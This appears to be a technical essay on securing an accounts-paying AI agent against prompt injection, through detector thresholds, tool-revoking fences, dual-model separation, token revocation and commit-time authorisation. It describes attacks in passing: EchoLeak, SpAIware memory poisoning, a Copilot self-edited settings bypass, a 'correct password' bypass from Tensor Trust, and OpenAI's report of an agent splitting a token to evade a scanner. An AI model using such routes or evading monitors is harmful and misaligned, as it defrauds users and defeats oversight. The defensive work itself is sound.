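The share of alarms that were correct from Abbasi and colleagues' detector fell from 7.6 to 3.9 per cent when the harmless sessions consisted only of cases designed to look suspicious. Hiding all the tool names, to imitate tools that the detector had never seen, raised its false-alarm rate from 19 to 66 per cent. If a system replaces tools mid-task, a variant with a new name might therefore make such a detector more likely to flag the agent just after a downgrade. Adding 1,200 characters to the injected text, which an attacker could do, cut the detector's detection rate from 77 to 3 per cent, although Abbasi and colleagues did not check whether the longer injections would still fool an agent.

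Small tests cannot rule out a false-alarm rate high enough to make most alarms wrong. If a monitor raises no false alarms in 200 harmless dialogues, its true false-alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.5 per cent. At that rate, if one session in 1,000 were harmful, only 6 per cent of alarms would be correct, even if the monitor caught every attack.

A company can withdraw tools whenever the agent reads untrusted content, whether or not anything looks wrong, so that it doesn't have to estimate the danger. If it relies on a detector instead, it has to decide what to do about an alarm that is probably false.

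### How likely harm has to be

The answer depends on what the response costs. Let p be the probability that a session is harmful once the alarm has gone off, L the loss that an intervention would prevent, and C the cost of intervening wrongly. Acting saves pL on average and wastes (1 − p)C. It is worthwhile if

pL > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to p > C / (L + C).

Suppose a fraudulent payment would cost the company £2,000. Wrongly downgrading the agent costs £20 of an employee's time, while wrongly terminating it costs £200, because somebody has to work out which bills it paid. Downgrading is worthwhile if the probability of a fraudulent payment is above 20/2,020, or about 1 per cent, and termination only if it is above 200/2,200, or 9.1 per cent.

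The detector's alarms are correct 8.7 per cent of the time, which is between the two break-even rates. On average, downgrading the agent after an alarm saves £174 and wastes £18, while terminating it saves the same amount but wastes £183. So the company should downgrade the agent, even though the alarm is probably false, but should not shut it down.

This calculation assumes that a downgrade prevents the whole loss, just as termination does. That is doubtful for the accounts agent. If the agent is hijacked and loses `pay_bill` and `update_ledger` but keeps `run_shell`, it may still find a way to pay. If a downgrade prevents only a fraction q of the loss, the downgrade threshold becomes C / (qL + C), and termination becomes the better choice once harm is likely enough.

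| Share of the loss a downgrade prevents | Downgrade beats doing nothing above | Termination beats a downgrade above |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | Never |
| 90% | 1.1% | 47% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 15% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 9.1% |

The downgrade can remain the best choice despite a fairly large error in the estimate of how much loss it prevents. At a probability of 8.7 per cent, it is the best choice as long as it prevents more than about 11 per cent of the loss. If it prevents less than a tenth, it is not the best response at any probability. The first thing to establish is therefore whether the agent has another route to the same harm, and a more accurate detector won't help with that.

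Delay weakens both responses. If £1,500 has already left the account when the alarm sounds, only £500 can still be saved, and the probability thresholds rise to 3.8 per cent for a downgrade that saves all of it and 29 per cent for termination. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a review of how to validate agents, says it is still an open question which monitors can detect drift early enough for containment to help. The formula also assumes that a correct intervention costs nothing. If tidying up after stopping the agent costs £200 even when the alarm is right, termination needs a probability above C/L, or 10 per cent when the full £2,000 can still be saved.

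*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) instead recommends basing the threshold on the number of alerts that staff can handle. The two approaches can conflict. A downgrade may be worthwhile at 1 per cent, but somebody will usually have to review each case before the agent gets its tools back, and a threshold that low could produce more cases than the accounts team has time for.

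### False alarms in working monitors

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a language model that checks a coding agent's riskier actions before they run. On 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic's employees, a quick first stage flagged 8.5 per cent of harmless actions. A second stage, which reasons about the flagged actions, reduced this to 0.4 per cent. But the two stages together missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, while the first stage alone missed 6.6 per cent.

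If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, a first-stage alarm would be right about 1.1 per cent of the time, and an alarm confirmed by the second stage about 17 per cent. With the accounts agent's costs, a first-stage alarm would barely justify a downgrade, while a confirmed alarm would justify even termination. But acting on every first-stage alarm would downgrade the agent about once every twelve actions, whereas the £20 estimate assumed an isolated mistake.

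Claude Code responds more lightly than either. It refuses the action, tells the agent why and lets it try something else, so a false alarm usually leads to just one retry. It stops the agent only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. Repeated refusals are stronger evidence than one, but less strong than they appear, because mistakes tend to cluster. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests a detector set to flag 5 per cent of calls. If the flags had been independent, about 69 per cent of episodes would have had at least one, but only 59 per cent did. Because a low flag rate per call can still disrupt most sessions, a system that withdraws a tool at the first flag needs a threshold set for the whole session.

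*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) gives an illustrative count from internal use of the coding agent Codex. Of 10,000 actions, 720 went beyond the agent's sandbox, the restricted area in which it can work freely, and so needed review. A separate reviewer agent refused seven. In four of those cases the working agent found a safer way to continue, and in the other three it stopped to ask the user. The reviewer also approved 99.1 per cent of a sample of requests that users had approved. The remaining 0.9 per cent would be the false-alarm rate if users were always right.

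People are unreliable at catching dangerous commands in permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In a study with 1,053 paid testers, a research firm replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time, while Claude Code's monitor blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Testers who had already answered 50 or more requests refused only about 5 per cent. The testers were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was testing its own product, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on sending every alarm to a person. Because the testers refused so few dangerous commands, user approvals are also a poor standard for deciding which alarms were false.

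Adding a detector to existing checks can do more harm than good even when its error rate looks small. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) reports a test on the messaging services Discord and Telegram in which adding a behavioural monitor raised the share of hostile messages blocked from 76.3 to 80.2 per cent and the share of legitimate messages blocked from 0.0 to 0.6 per cent. About half the messages in the test were hostile. If only one in 1,000 were, about 0.6 per cent of the additional blocked messages would be hostile, too few to justify even the £20 downgrade.

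Long tasks need a monitor that considers more than one action at a time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent that split an authentication token into two pieces and reassembled it later so a scanner would not recognise it. OpenAI now has a monitor that follows the whole session, pauses it when something looks wrong and lets the user resume after a false alarm. The company says the first version was deliberately conservative and it has since reduced unnecessary interruptions, but it gives no false-alarm rate. Such a rate can take a long time to measure. In a smaller trial, described in *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), a monitor ran for twelve days in a production system without raising an alarm, so its precision could not be calculated.

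*ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests how much false alarms reduce task completion in running agents. Its monitor applies fixed rules first and sends unclear cases to language models for review. With Codex as the agent, successful attacks hidden in otherwise legitimate tasks fell from 39.6 to 2.6 per cent, while the share of tasks completed fell only from 83.8 to 83.1 per cent. These results are encouraging, but they can't confirm the £20 estimate for a mistaken downgrade, because ClawSentry blocks or defers actions and does not replace the agent's tools. The accounts team could measure that cost directly by withdrawing `pay_bill` at random points in harmless test runs and recording how much extra work each withdrawal causes.

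## Withdrawing tools before untrusted content can use them

A system that withdraws dangerous tools whenever the agent opens a message from outside doesn't need a prompt injection detector, because it only has to know where the text came from. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) states the underlying principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger consequential actions.

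This trigger catches every attack that arrives through a channel marked as untrusted, but it also goes off for every legitimate invoice. With the earlier figures of 10 harmful sessions in 10,000 and a £2,000 loss from each, the trigger is worthwhile only if losing the tools costs less than about £2 per session, a tenth of the £20 estimate for a mistaken downgrade. Attacks would probably become more common if they succeeded, which favours withdrawing the tools, but the company still needs a cheap way to do it.

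### The capability monitor and the fence

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, models the component that withdraws the tools as a capability monitor. It sits between the agent and its tools, keeps a set C of the tools the agent may currently use, and follows three rules:

```
agent calls tool t:              allow if t is in C, otherwise deny
trusted input v arrives:         C ← C ∪ grant(v)
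agent reads untrusted content:   C ← C \ R
```

The monitor acts as a fence if R, the fixed set of tools it revokes, contains every tool that an injection could call. For the accounts agent, R would include `pay_bill`, `update_ledger`, `fetch_web` and `run_shell`. When the agent asks to open the suspicious invoice, the monitor allows the read and removes these four tools before the text reaches the model.

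This leaves `read_mail` and `query_ledger` available, although an injection could call them too. That should not cause leaks, because Dongol treats any data an injection could look up as already in the agent's memory, and the proof covers injected calls that use all of that memory. `fetch_web` must be withdrawn because the address it requests can carry data out.

### The fence theorem

If the fence closes at the first untrusted read and never reopens, an attacker learns nothing from an injection that they could not have learned from the same agent without it. Dongol makes this precise by comparing the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys instructions in untrusted content.

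The comparison is useful because many agents disclose private data on purpose. If the accounts agent tells suppliers whether an invoice has been paid, its replies depend on the ledger, and a rule against any such dependence would forbid them. Under Dongol's definition, an injection does additional harm if it obtains something an honest question would not have, such as another supplier's bank details, but not if it obtains an answer the supplier could have got by asking.

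Each run of an agent has secrets (the private values it reads), attacker actions (the untrusted text it reads) and observations (the calls that the attacker can see). Two runs form a leak if the attacker's text is the same but the observations differ, because the attacker can then tell the secrets apart. The theorem is:

```
Suppose that no trusted input grants a tool in R, and that
every instruction the model may obey calls a tool in R.

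Then for every plan and every schedule of obedience,
if the agent has runs a and b with
    actions(a) = actions(b)   and   observations(a) ≠ observations(b),
the reference agent has runs a′ and b′ with
    secrets(a′) = secrets(a)  and   secrets(b′) = secrets(b),
    actions(a′) = actions(b′) and   observations(a′) ≠ observations(b′).
```

Runs a′ and b′ must start with the same memory as a and b, but their attacker text may differ, so an honest question can justify an injected one. In this version, the attacker sees the contents and order of the agent's messages but not their timing.

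The proof compares the agent with the reference agent step by step. Before the first untrusted read, the model's input contains no hostile text, so both agents take the same steps. At that read, the monitor removes the tools in R, so none of them is available while the model's input contains untrusted text. If the model follows an injected instruction, the monitor denies the call and nothing else changes, so the reference agent can wait. When the agent returns to its plan, both agents again take the same steps, and the monitor makes the same decisions for both. Every run of the agent therefore matches a run of the reference agent with the same secrets, untrusted text and visible calls.

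Dongol produced the proof with help from Claude Code and checked it in Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies each logical step, so an error in the reasoning is unlikely. The main question is whether real agents meet the proof's assumptions.

### Agents outside the assumptions

The theorem requires a planner to fix the sequence of tool calls, including any branches, before the agent reads anything untrusted, and ordinary software must then carry out the plan. Many current agents do not work this way. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes the typical agent as one where the model chooses a call, sees the result and then chooses the next one. The accounts agent does the same. A fence would still stop it from calling `pay_bill`, but the theorem doesn't apply because there is no fixed plan to compare its behaviour with. An injection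 could still influence, for example, which other messages the agent opens and what it reports to the manager.

The theorem also requires each injection to be a single call. Dongol describes an agent that reads a secret and an email and then sends the email back to its author. A longer injection can overwrite the stored email with the secret without making a call, so the agent's planned message sends the secret out. The fence cannot prevent this because the plan needs the sending tool. A version of the theorem covers longer injections, but only if the system discards any changes they make to the agent's memory and the fence also covers the reads they attempt.

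Finally, the theorem assumes that the schedule on which the model obeys is fixed in advance. Any schedule is allowed if it doesn't depend on a secret or on the monitor's responses. A real model might break this assumption by trying `run_shell` because the monitor has just refused `pay_bill`. If the fence covers both tools, the second call fails as well, so the gap may matter little in practice.

The guarantee also depends on the software around the agent. Every call and every untrusted read must pass through the monitor, so the guarantee fails if a browser or shell has its own route to the network. The attacker must not see refusals, because an error message can reveal which permissions the user has granted. The theorem excludes tools whose replies the attacker can write after seeing the request, such as a search engine the attacker runs.

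### When the fence has to close

*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) extends the analysis from leaks to hijacks, in which an injection makes the agent act in a way that the reference agent never would, given the same trusted inputs. Suppose the plan is to pay the latest invoice. If the invoice also tells the agent to send £1,000 to a fraudster called Mallory, and the agent does, that is a hijack, because no invoice could make the reference agent pay twice. But if the invoice tells the agent to change the payee to Mallory, and the agent does, that does not count as a hijack, because an invoice that named Mallory as the payee would have led the reference agent to make the same payment.

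If the accounts agent's plan is to pay whatever account is listed on an invoice, Dongol's test does not count paying the fraudulent account on the suspicious invoice as a hijack. The plan is at fault, and the company has to fix it by checking the account number.

An attack can leak data without hijacking the agent. In the EchoLeak attack, an email made Microsoft 365 Copilot put the user's data into the address of an image in its answer, and the user's software sent the data out when it fetched the image. Copilot already included images in its answers, so the action itself was normal.

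Dongol tests several ways of timing the fence on small model agents. The table adapts them to the accounts agent. A "pass" means that an injection cannot make the agent do anything the reference agent could not do.

| Order of events | Leaks | Hijacks |
|---|---|---|
| The fence closes at or before the opening of the invoice | Pass | Pass |
| The agent opens the invoice, the fence closes, and the agent queries the ledger | Fail | Fail |
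| The agent opens the invoice, queries the ledger, and the fence closes | Fail | Fail |
| The fence closes in time, but the tools return while the invoice is still in the model's input | Fail | Fail |
| The fence closes in time, and the tools return only in a fresh session | Pass | Pass |

If the fence closes after the ledger query, the model can follow the invoice's instructions in the gap and send the query results to the attacker through `fetch_web`. Closing the fence just before the query protects those results, but not what the agent already had in memory, such as bank details from invoices it processed that morning. Even if the gap lasts only one step, the agent can make a payment in that time.

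Restoring tools too early creates the same risk again. Suppose the agent finishes with the suspicious invoice, and the manager then asks it to pay an approved batch of bills, which restores `pay_bill`. The manager's request is genuine, but the hostile paragraph is still in the model's input, and the model may now obey it. Starting a fresh session removes the paragraph before the tools are restored. For an agent that runs indefinitely, the proof also requires that the model cannot obey injections forever without returning to its plan.

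A session is fresh only if no hostile content carries over from earlier sessions. Dongol models an attack called SpAIware, in which a web page made ChatGPT save an instruction in its long-term memory. ChatGPT then loaded the instruction into later conversations and sent the user's messages to the attacker. The accounts agent would have the same problem if it kept notes about suppliers between sessions, so the fence has to treat loading those notes as an untrusted read.

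Tool descriptions can be untrusted too. If an outside server supplies one of the agent's tools, that tool's description enters the model's input at the start of the session, before the agent has opened any mail. The system must therefore withdraw any tools that untrusted content could misuse at the start of the session. Revoking only the outside server's tools isn't enough, because the description can contain instructions to misuse a trusted one.

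### Paying the honest bill

A fence that revokes `pay_bill` when the agent opens an invoice also prevents the agent from paying that invoice. Relative security doesn't measure this loss because the reference agent runs under the same monitor and loses the same tool. Even a monitor that denied every call would satisfy relative security, so a company has to measure separately how much work the agent completes.

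One attack that Dongol models comes from AgentDojo's banking tasks. A user asks an agent to pay a bill, and the bill contains an instruction to send money to the attacker as well. Without a defence, the agent makes both payments, but with a fence it makes neither.

A similar problem arises in Dongol's model of an attack on an agent connected to the code-hosting service GitHub. The user asked the agent to look at a public repository's open issues, and an attacker had posted an issue with instructions to publish private data in a pull request, which is a proposed change to the repository. A fence would block that pull request, but the agent may need to open a pull request to deal with an issue.

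A payee list blocks fewer payments than revoking `pay_bill`, because the monitor checks each payment against the user's known billers and refuses only other recipients. In Dongol's model this gives the same protection as a fence against injections that pay an unlisted recipient, and the agent can still pay the genuine bill. It does not stop an injection that pays a listed biller a second time.

| | Fence on `pay_bill` | Payee list |
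|---|---|---|
| Honest bill from a listed supplier | Blocked | Paid |
| Honest bill from a new supplier | Blocked | Blocked |
| Injected payment to an unlisted account | Blocked | Blocked |
| Injected second payment to a listed supplier | Blocked | Paid |

For the accounts agent, the payee list is probably the better choice. The finance department can ask a company it knows to refund a duplicate payment, but it may not be able to recover money sent to a fraudster. The ceiling suggested earlier, which permits payments only to accounts in the ledger on the first of the month, is already such a list.

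The agent must not be able to edit the monitor's list of payees. If the monitor looked up payees in the live ledger, an injection could make the agent add the attacker's account with `update_ledger` and then pay it. GitHub's coding agent Copilot had this type of flaw in 2025. It asked the user before running terminal commands, but it could edit its own settings file without asking, and one setting turned off the confirmations. A hostile comment in a source file could make it change that setting and then run a command.

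The company could also have a manager approve each payment after the agent has read the invoice. The approval has to specify the exact payee and amount. If it covers whichever `pay_bill` call comes next, the agent can use it for an injected payment before making the intended one.

### Keeping the text away from the tools

A fence takes tools away from a model that has read untrusted text. Another way to pay a legitimate bill is to split the work between two models, so that one reads the invoice without any tools and the other uses `pay_bill` without seeing the text.

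Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the dual LLM pattern, in which a privileged model plans the work and calls the tools, while a quarantined model processes untrusted text. For example, the quarantined model might find the account number in an invoice and store it under a label such as `$ACCOUNT`. The privileged model uses the label in a call to `pay_bill`, and ordinary software replaces the label with the number when it makes the call. The privileged model never reads the invoice, so it cannot follow an instruction there to make another payment.

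Their paper covers five other patterns, some of them simpler:

- In plan-then-execute, the agent fixes its list of calls before it reads any outside data, as in Dongol's model. A hostile calendar entry can't add an email to the plan, but it can change the text of an email that the plan already includes.
- In code-then-execute, the model writes a program that calls the tools and hands untrusted text to models without them.
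- In map-reduce, a separate model examines each file and returns a tightly restricted answer, such as whether the file is an invoice. A hostile file can get itself misclassified but cannot affect how the system treats the others.
- In the action-selector pattern, the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results.
- In context minimisation, the system deletes the user's request from the model's input once it has served its purpose, in case the request itself contains an injection.

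All six restrict what an agent can do, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as they depend on current language models.

Separation doesn't prevent the quarantined model from giving a false answer. If it can see both private notes and a hostile email, the email can make it copy the notes into a reply that the plan then sends. Dongol finds that this agent leaks data without being hijacked, since sending a reply was part of the plan. Labelling private values and refusing to send them prevents the leak, but in his example it also blocks the honest reply.

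The quarantined model also shouldn't decide whether somebody is who they claim to be. Dongol examined records from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players tell a model to grant access only to people who know a secret code. Typing the words "correct password" in square brackets instead of a code got past 43 of the 77 working defences on which somebody had tried it. Asking a model whether an invoice's account number matches the one on file would be similarly risky for the accounts agent, because the invoice could contain an instruction to answer yes. The model should only extract the number, and ordinary code should do the comparison.

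Kim and colleagues' Prompt Flow Integrity (PFI) splits work between two agents and checks individual calls. A trusted agent handles trusted data, and an untrusted agent with fewer privileges handles everything else. The trusted agent receives an identifier in place of any untrusted text, and guardrails check for misuse of untrusted data in privileged calls. These checks are necessary because an attacker doesn't always need to inject an instruction. For example, if a user asks an agent to find and follow a program's installation guide online, a fake guide can lead the agent to install malware.

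Kim and colleagues report that no attacks succeeded against PFI on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and the operating-system tasks of AgentBench. On a combined measure of completing tasks and resisting attacks, PFI scored 55.7 per cent on AgentDojo and 67.8 per cent on AgentBench, while an ordinary agent scored 27.8 and 2.6 per cent respectively. Since no attacks succeeded, PFI presumably fell short of 100 per cent because it did not complete some tasks. That shortfall would be too large for a company that wanted the agent to process every invoice unaided.

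The accounts agent's work may be easier to separate than most. A quarantined model could extract the supplier, account number, amount and invoice number from each message, and ordinary code could check the account against the payee list and reject any invoice number the company has already paid. The agent would then pay most honest bills without having `pay_bill` and the text of an invoice at the same time. A listed supplier could still overcharge, so the company would also need to check each invoice amount against the original order.

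## Making a revocation take effect

In Dongol's model, the monitor removes a tool from a set and refuses the next call to it. The accounts agent's tools run on several machines, so a revocation can take longer to take effect. Suppose a manager withdraws the agent's permission to use `update_ledger` at 14:00. The policy service, which records the agent's permissions and issues its credentials, stores the change immediately. But the ledger service runs elsewhere and accepts any write that carries an unexpired token signed by the policy service. The harness fetched a one-hour token at 13:40, so the ledger service keeps accepting writes until 14:40.

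The revocation takes effect only when the ledger service, or another enforcement point in front of it, starts refusing calls to update the ledger. Hiding `update_ledger` from the model isn't enough, because any software that holds the token can still make those calls.

### Expiry, lookup and pushed events

The simplest approach is to wait for the token to expire. Microsoft 365 used to work this way, and according to Microsoft, a user could by default keep access for up to an hour after an administrator revoked it. Wong (2025), in *Real-Time Security with Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE) comes to Azure DevOps*, gives the same traditional token life for Microsoft's software development platform. Five-minute tokens would shorten the delay, but the harness would have to renew them twelve times an hour, and the agent would stop working if a renewal failed.

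With token lookup, which the OAuth standards call introspection, the ledger service checks with the policy service before each write that the token is still valid. This removes most of the delay, but every write then depends on a second service being available. OAuth also has a revocation request, which software holding a token can send to the issuer to cancel that token. The request goes only to the issuer, so it has no effect if the ledger service never looks tokens up.

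The policy service can also push the change to the ledger service as soon as it happens. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework is a standard for sending security events between services, and its Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines events that affect sessions already under way. Microsoft's continuous access evaluation is based on CAEP and became generally available in January 2022, according to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026).

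These methods differ greatly in how much the agent can do after losing its permission. Suppose it writes to the ledger every ten seconds, and the revocation is equally likely to come at any moment in the token's 60-minute life. On average, 30 minutes remain:

```
expiry:   30 minutes × 6 writes per minute      = 180 writes
push:     5 seconds ÷ 10 seconds per write      = 0.5 writes
```

| How the ledger service finds out | Average delay | Average writes after revocation |
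|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token expires | 30 minutes | 180 |
| 5-minute token expires | 2.5 minutes | 15 |
| Event arrives after 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 90 |
| Event arrives after 5 seconds | 5 seconds | 0.5 |
| Lookup, with answers reused for a minute | 30 seconds | About 3 |
| Lookup before every write | Almost none | Almost none |

The first figure could be too low. If the harness fetches a new token for each task and the agent reads a hostile invoice early on, most of the token's hour remains and the number of writes approaches 360.

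An average of half a write per revocation means that one write gets through after half of all revocations, which is too many for a fence. The harness has to revoke the tools, wait until every enforcement point confirms the change, and only then fetch the invoice.

### What Microsoft's system can revoke

Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* states a goal of delivering critical events in near real time, but says they can take up to 15 minutes to arrive. Rules about network locations take effect instantly. A service that notices a change in a user's network location can also report it back to the token issuer.

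Graslie reports in *Where Continuous Access Evaluation Stops Being Continuous* that software that supports the system receives tokens lasting up to 28 hours, while other software stays on one-hour tokens. Graslie argues that the longer token is safer because Microsoft can cancel it before it expires. That is true as long as the cancellation event arrives. If the event were lost and nothing else stopped the accounts agent, its token would have 14 hours left on average, enough for 5,040 writes. A company that builds its own system with long tokens and pushed events should make the ledger service check regularly that the connection to the policy service works, and refuse writes if it doesn't.

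A bigger limitation for agents is what the events describe. The first version responded to five, according to Microsoft:

- an administrator deletes or disables an account
- somebody changes or resets its password
- the account gains multi-factor authentication
- an administrator revokes all of its refresh tokens, which software uses to obtain new access tokens
- Microsoft's software detects a raised risk for the user

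All five concern a whole account. If `query_ledger` and `update_ledger` use the same account, disabling it removes both, and the agent can no longer look up what it has already done. The company could give each tool its own account and disable only the one used by `update_ledger`. CAEP itself is more flexible. Shajari notes that cooperating services can use its signals to reduce access as well as end it.

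### A forwarder the owner can switch off

Researchers met the same problem in the 1970s in capability systems, where a program can use a resource if it holds a reference to it. References are easy to pass on, so the owner of a file can't simply ask for one back. David Redell's solution, now known as the caretaker pattern, was to hand out a reference to a small forwarding program instead of the file:

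```
target ← ledger

when the agent sends a call:   if target is set, pass the call on
                               otherwise refuse it
when the owner revokes:        clear target
```

Every copy the agent makes of its reference leads to the same forwarder, so clearing one variable disables them all. The owner can also give each recipient a separate forwarder and switch off only one.

For the accounts agent, the forwarder would be a gateway that holds the ledger credential, while the agent has only the gateway's address. If the harness clears the gateway's target before opening an invoice, the next `update_ledger` call fails even if the ledger token is still valid. The agent must not be able to write to the settings that control permissions, including the gateway's target.

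A caretaker controls only the calls that pass through it. If the agent can get the ledger credential through `run_shell`, the company has to cancel the credential as well. Replies can create a similar bypass. If the agent requests a report through the gateway, the ledger service might return a link that works without further checks. Switching off the forwarder doesn't disable that link, so the gateway would have to replace the link with one that leads back through the gateway.

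### Actions approved before the change

Even a revocation that reaches every service at once can fail to stop an action that was approved earlier but hasn't yet been carried out. For example, the gateway might approve a payment at 13:59 and put it in a queue for the bank. A separate program that takes the payment from the queue at 14:05 may still treat it as approved, although the agent has since lost `pay_bill`.

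ACCA, Shajari's framework, handles this with an authority epoch, a number that increases by one each time the agent's effective authority changes. The gateway attaches the current epoch to every action it approves. In his example, a trading agent obtains approval for an order under epoch 41, and the order waits in a queue. New evidence then reduces the agent's trading limit, which starts epoch 42. The program that submits orders compares the two epochs and rejects the order because the numbers differ. The order then needs a complete new authorisation under epoch 42, which may be refused.

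Nobody has edited a policy in this example, so a system that reacts only to policy edits would let the order through.

ACCA's prototype tested a shorter version, in which an action approved under epoch 1 arrived after epoch 2 had begun. A local gateway refused it, and the simulated broker received no call. The test presented the old approval directly to the gateway, without a queue or an outside broker.

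The epoch covers the agent's whole set of permissions, so any change to them invalidates every waiting action. If the company lowers the limit on `pay_bill`, a queued correction to the ledger also has to go through authorisation again. This is safe but wasteful, and an agent whose permissions change with every invoice would keep having its waiting actions reauthorised. Shajari mentions separate epochs for each task or resource as a possible extension.

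The opposite problem arises when somebody withdraws one approval but the agent's general permissions stay the same. Suppose a trading agent may place orders of up to $10,000, and the compliance team approves an $8,000 order, then withdraws the approval. The limit is still $10,000, so the epoch doesn't change. Shajari proposes a second version number for such cases, but the prototype doesn't include it.

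### Where the last check has to be

The epoch can also change in the short time between comparing epochs and carrying out the action. If the program confirms that epoch 41 is current, but epoch 42 begins before it submits the order, the order is out of date even though the check passed.

A commit point is the last moment at which an effect can still be withheld. A payment may have several stages, since the company records that it intends to pay, sends the request, and waits for the bank to accept it before updating the ledger. Each stage needs its own answer to how late a revocation can arrive. Shajari compares several designs, and three of them would work as follows for the accounts agent:

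| Design | When the revocation can arrive too late |
|---|---|
| Check when the agent makes the request | Any time after the request, including while it waits in a queue |
| Check immediately before contacting the bank | In the short gap between the check and the bank's acceptance |
| Check and write in one database transaction | Only after the transaction, if the permission and the protected data share the same transaction |

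The company can use the last design for its own ledger, but probably not for `pay_bill`, because the bank doesn't consult the company's policy service while processing a payment. The best option there is a check just before the request is sent, unless the bank can hold payments for later confirmation. A refund may repair the damage afterwards, but it isn't a revocation.

### Commit-time authorisation

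An epoch shows whether the agent's authority has changed, but not whether the payment being made is the one the manager approved. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes commit-time authorisation, which requires a complete and current justification for the exact effect at the moment it happens. The justification has five parts, shown here for a £4,200 payment to the printing firm.

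| Evidence | What it has to establish | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | A live approval covers this exact effect | The manager has approved the payment and not withdrawn the approval |
| Premise | The facts behind the approval still hold | The supplier's bank details are unchanged |
| Dependency | The steps that had to come first are complete | The check against the original order has finished |
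| Binding | The request matches what was approved | The payee, amount and invoice number are the same |
| Eligibility | This route to the effect is still open | Nobody has cancelled the payment run |

The agent can propose the payment and say which approval it relies on, but it can't supply the evidence. That comes from whoever is responsible for each fact, so the ledger service confirms the bank details and the approval service confirms the approval. A policy always requires a grant and a binding, but can omit the other parts where they don't apply.

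Santos-Grueiro collected seventeen published and fixed security advisories for three agent products, Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, in which an approval did not cover what the product did. In twelve, nothing had changed since the approval. For example, Cursor showed the user a command but not all of its arguments, and OpenClaw applied an approval for a command in one directory to the same command in another. In the other five, the approval still applied after something had changed. OpenClaw ran a script that had been rewritten after the user approved it, and in another case ran a queued action after the policy had become stricter.

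Only that last case clearly involves someone withdrawing authority, so the collection is better evidence of badly matched approvals than of failed revocations. Thirteen of the seventeen cases concern OpenClaw. Santos-Grueiro makes no claim about how often such failures occur.

However, common agent software has this gap. LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, can pause for a person to approve a tool call, but when it resumes it doesn't check whether the approval or the underlying facts have changed. In one experiment, the owner changed the relevant facts during this pause. LangChain carried out all 28 writes anyway, but none when commit-time checks were added. The models could not have prevented the writes, because they had no turn between the change and the write.

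### Why approvals must not be combined

A service that checks each of the five parts separately can still make a serious mistake. Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with changes to a support ticket, and the same thing could happen to the accounts agent:

1. The supplier's record is at version 7, and a manager gives approval 3 for a payment.
2. Somebody changes the supplier's bank account, which creates version 8.
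3. A second manager gives approval 4 for a payment to the new account, becomes suspicious and withdraws it.
4. Nobody withdraws approval 3.

The service first looks for a live approval and finds approval 3. It then looks for evidence that matches the current bank details and finds the evidence that came with approval 4, which names version 8. The approval and the evidence are both genuine and current, so the payment goes to the new account, even though the first manager never saw that account and the second decided against it.

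The rule has to be that one approval passes every test:

```
safe:     some approval has all its own evidence in order
unsafe:   for each kind of evidence, some approval has it in order
```

To enforce this, each piece of evidence identifies the approval it was issued for, and the service refuses to combine evidence from different approvals. Approval 3 fails because its bank details are out of date, and approval 4 fails because the manager withdrew it. If a third manager approved the payment to the new account, that approval would be enough by itself, and the two failed ones wouldn't block the payment.

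Santos-Grueiro produced this failure only in constructed cases, and none of the seventeen advisories describes it. It seems most likely in companies where one service handles approvals and another tracks changes to records, since each service can return a correct result for its own check.

### Checking in the same step as the write

CommitGate, Santos-Grueiro's implementation, looks for a complete justification before passing a request on. This first check is provisional. The service that makes the change checks again, in the same indivisible step as the write, so a revocation can't fall between the two. When the approvals and the ledger are in one database, the second check is an ordinary transaction:

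```
begin transaction
    lock the approval and the supplier record
    if one approval satisfies every condition:   make the change
    otherwise:                                   refuse it
end transaction
```

A ledger service that does all of this itself is just as safe without CommitGate. CommitGate is useful mainly when a company wants to use the same checking code for several services, or wants an explanation of which evidence was missing.

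The transaction doesn't work if a separate service keeps the approvals, because the ledger can't lock another service's records. Santos-Grueiro tested several alternatives with a ticket service and a separate approval service. Checking the ticket's version number detected neither kind of late revocation, because withdrawing an approval leaves the ticket unchanged. Querying the approval service again stopped the write if the approval had already been withdrawn, but not if it was withdrawn just after the service responded.

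CommitGate handles both cases with a reservation. The approval service issues a single-use, short-lived permit for one exact change. The ticket service uses up the permit in the same step as the write. If the manager withdraws the approval before the permit is issued, the approval service does not issue it.

Revoking permission after a permit has been issued doesn't cancel the permit. With a one-second permit, the change can still happen for up to a second after the revocation, plus any difference between the two services' clocks. Stopping it sooner would require either permits that the approval service can cancel or a single commit that includes both services.

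Permits also can't be too short-lived, or they expire before they are used. In one test on a desktop computer, sixteen workers shared a single client process, and the typical delay before using a permit was 342 milliseconds. Almost no changes finished within a 100-millisecond limit. With separate processes on cloud machines, about 96 per cent finished within that limit, and nearly all did within 300 milliseconds.

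CommitGate's first check took, on average, 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer than simpler code that applied the same policy. The complete path, including the permit and the write, took 47 to 57 milliseconds. A model usually takes much longer than that to choose its next call, so the delay is a poor reason to leave out the checks.

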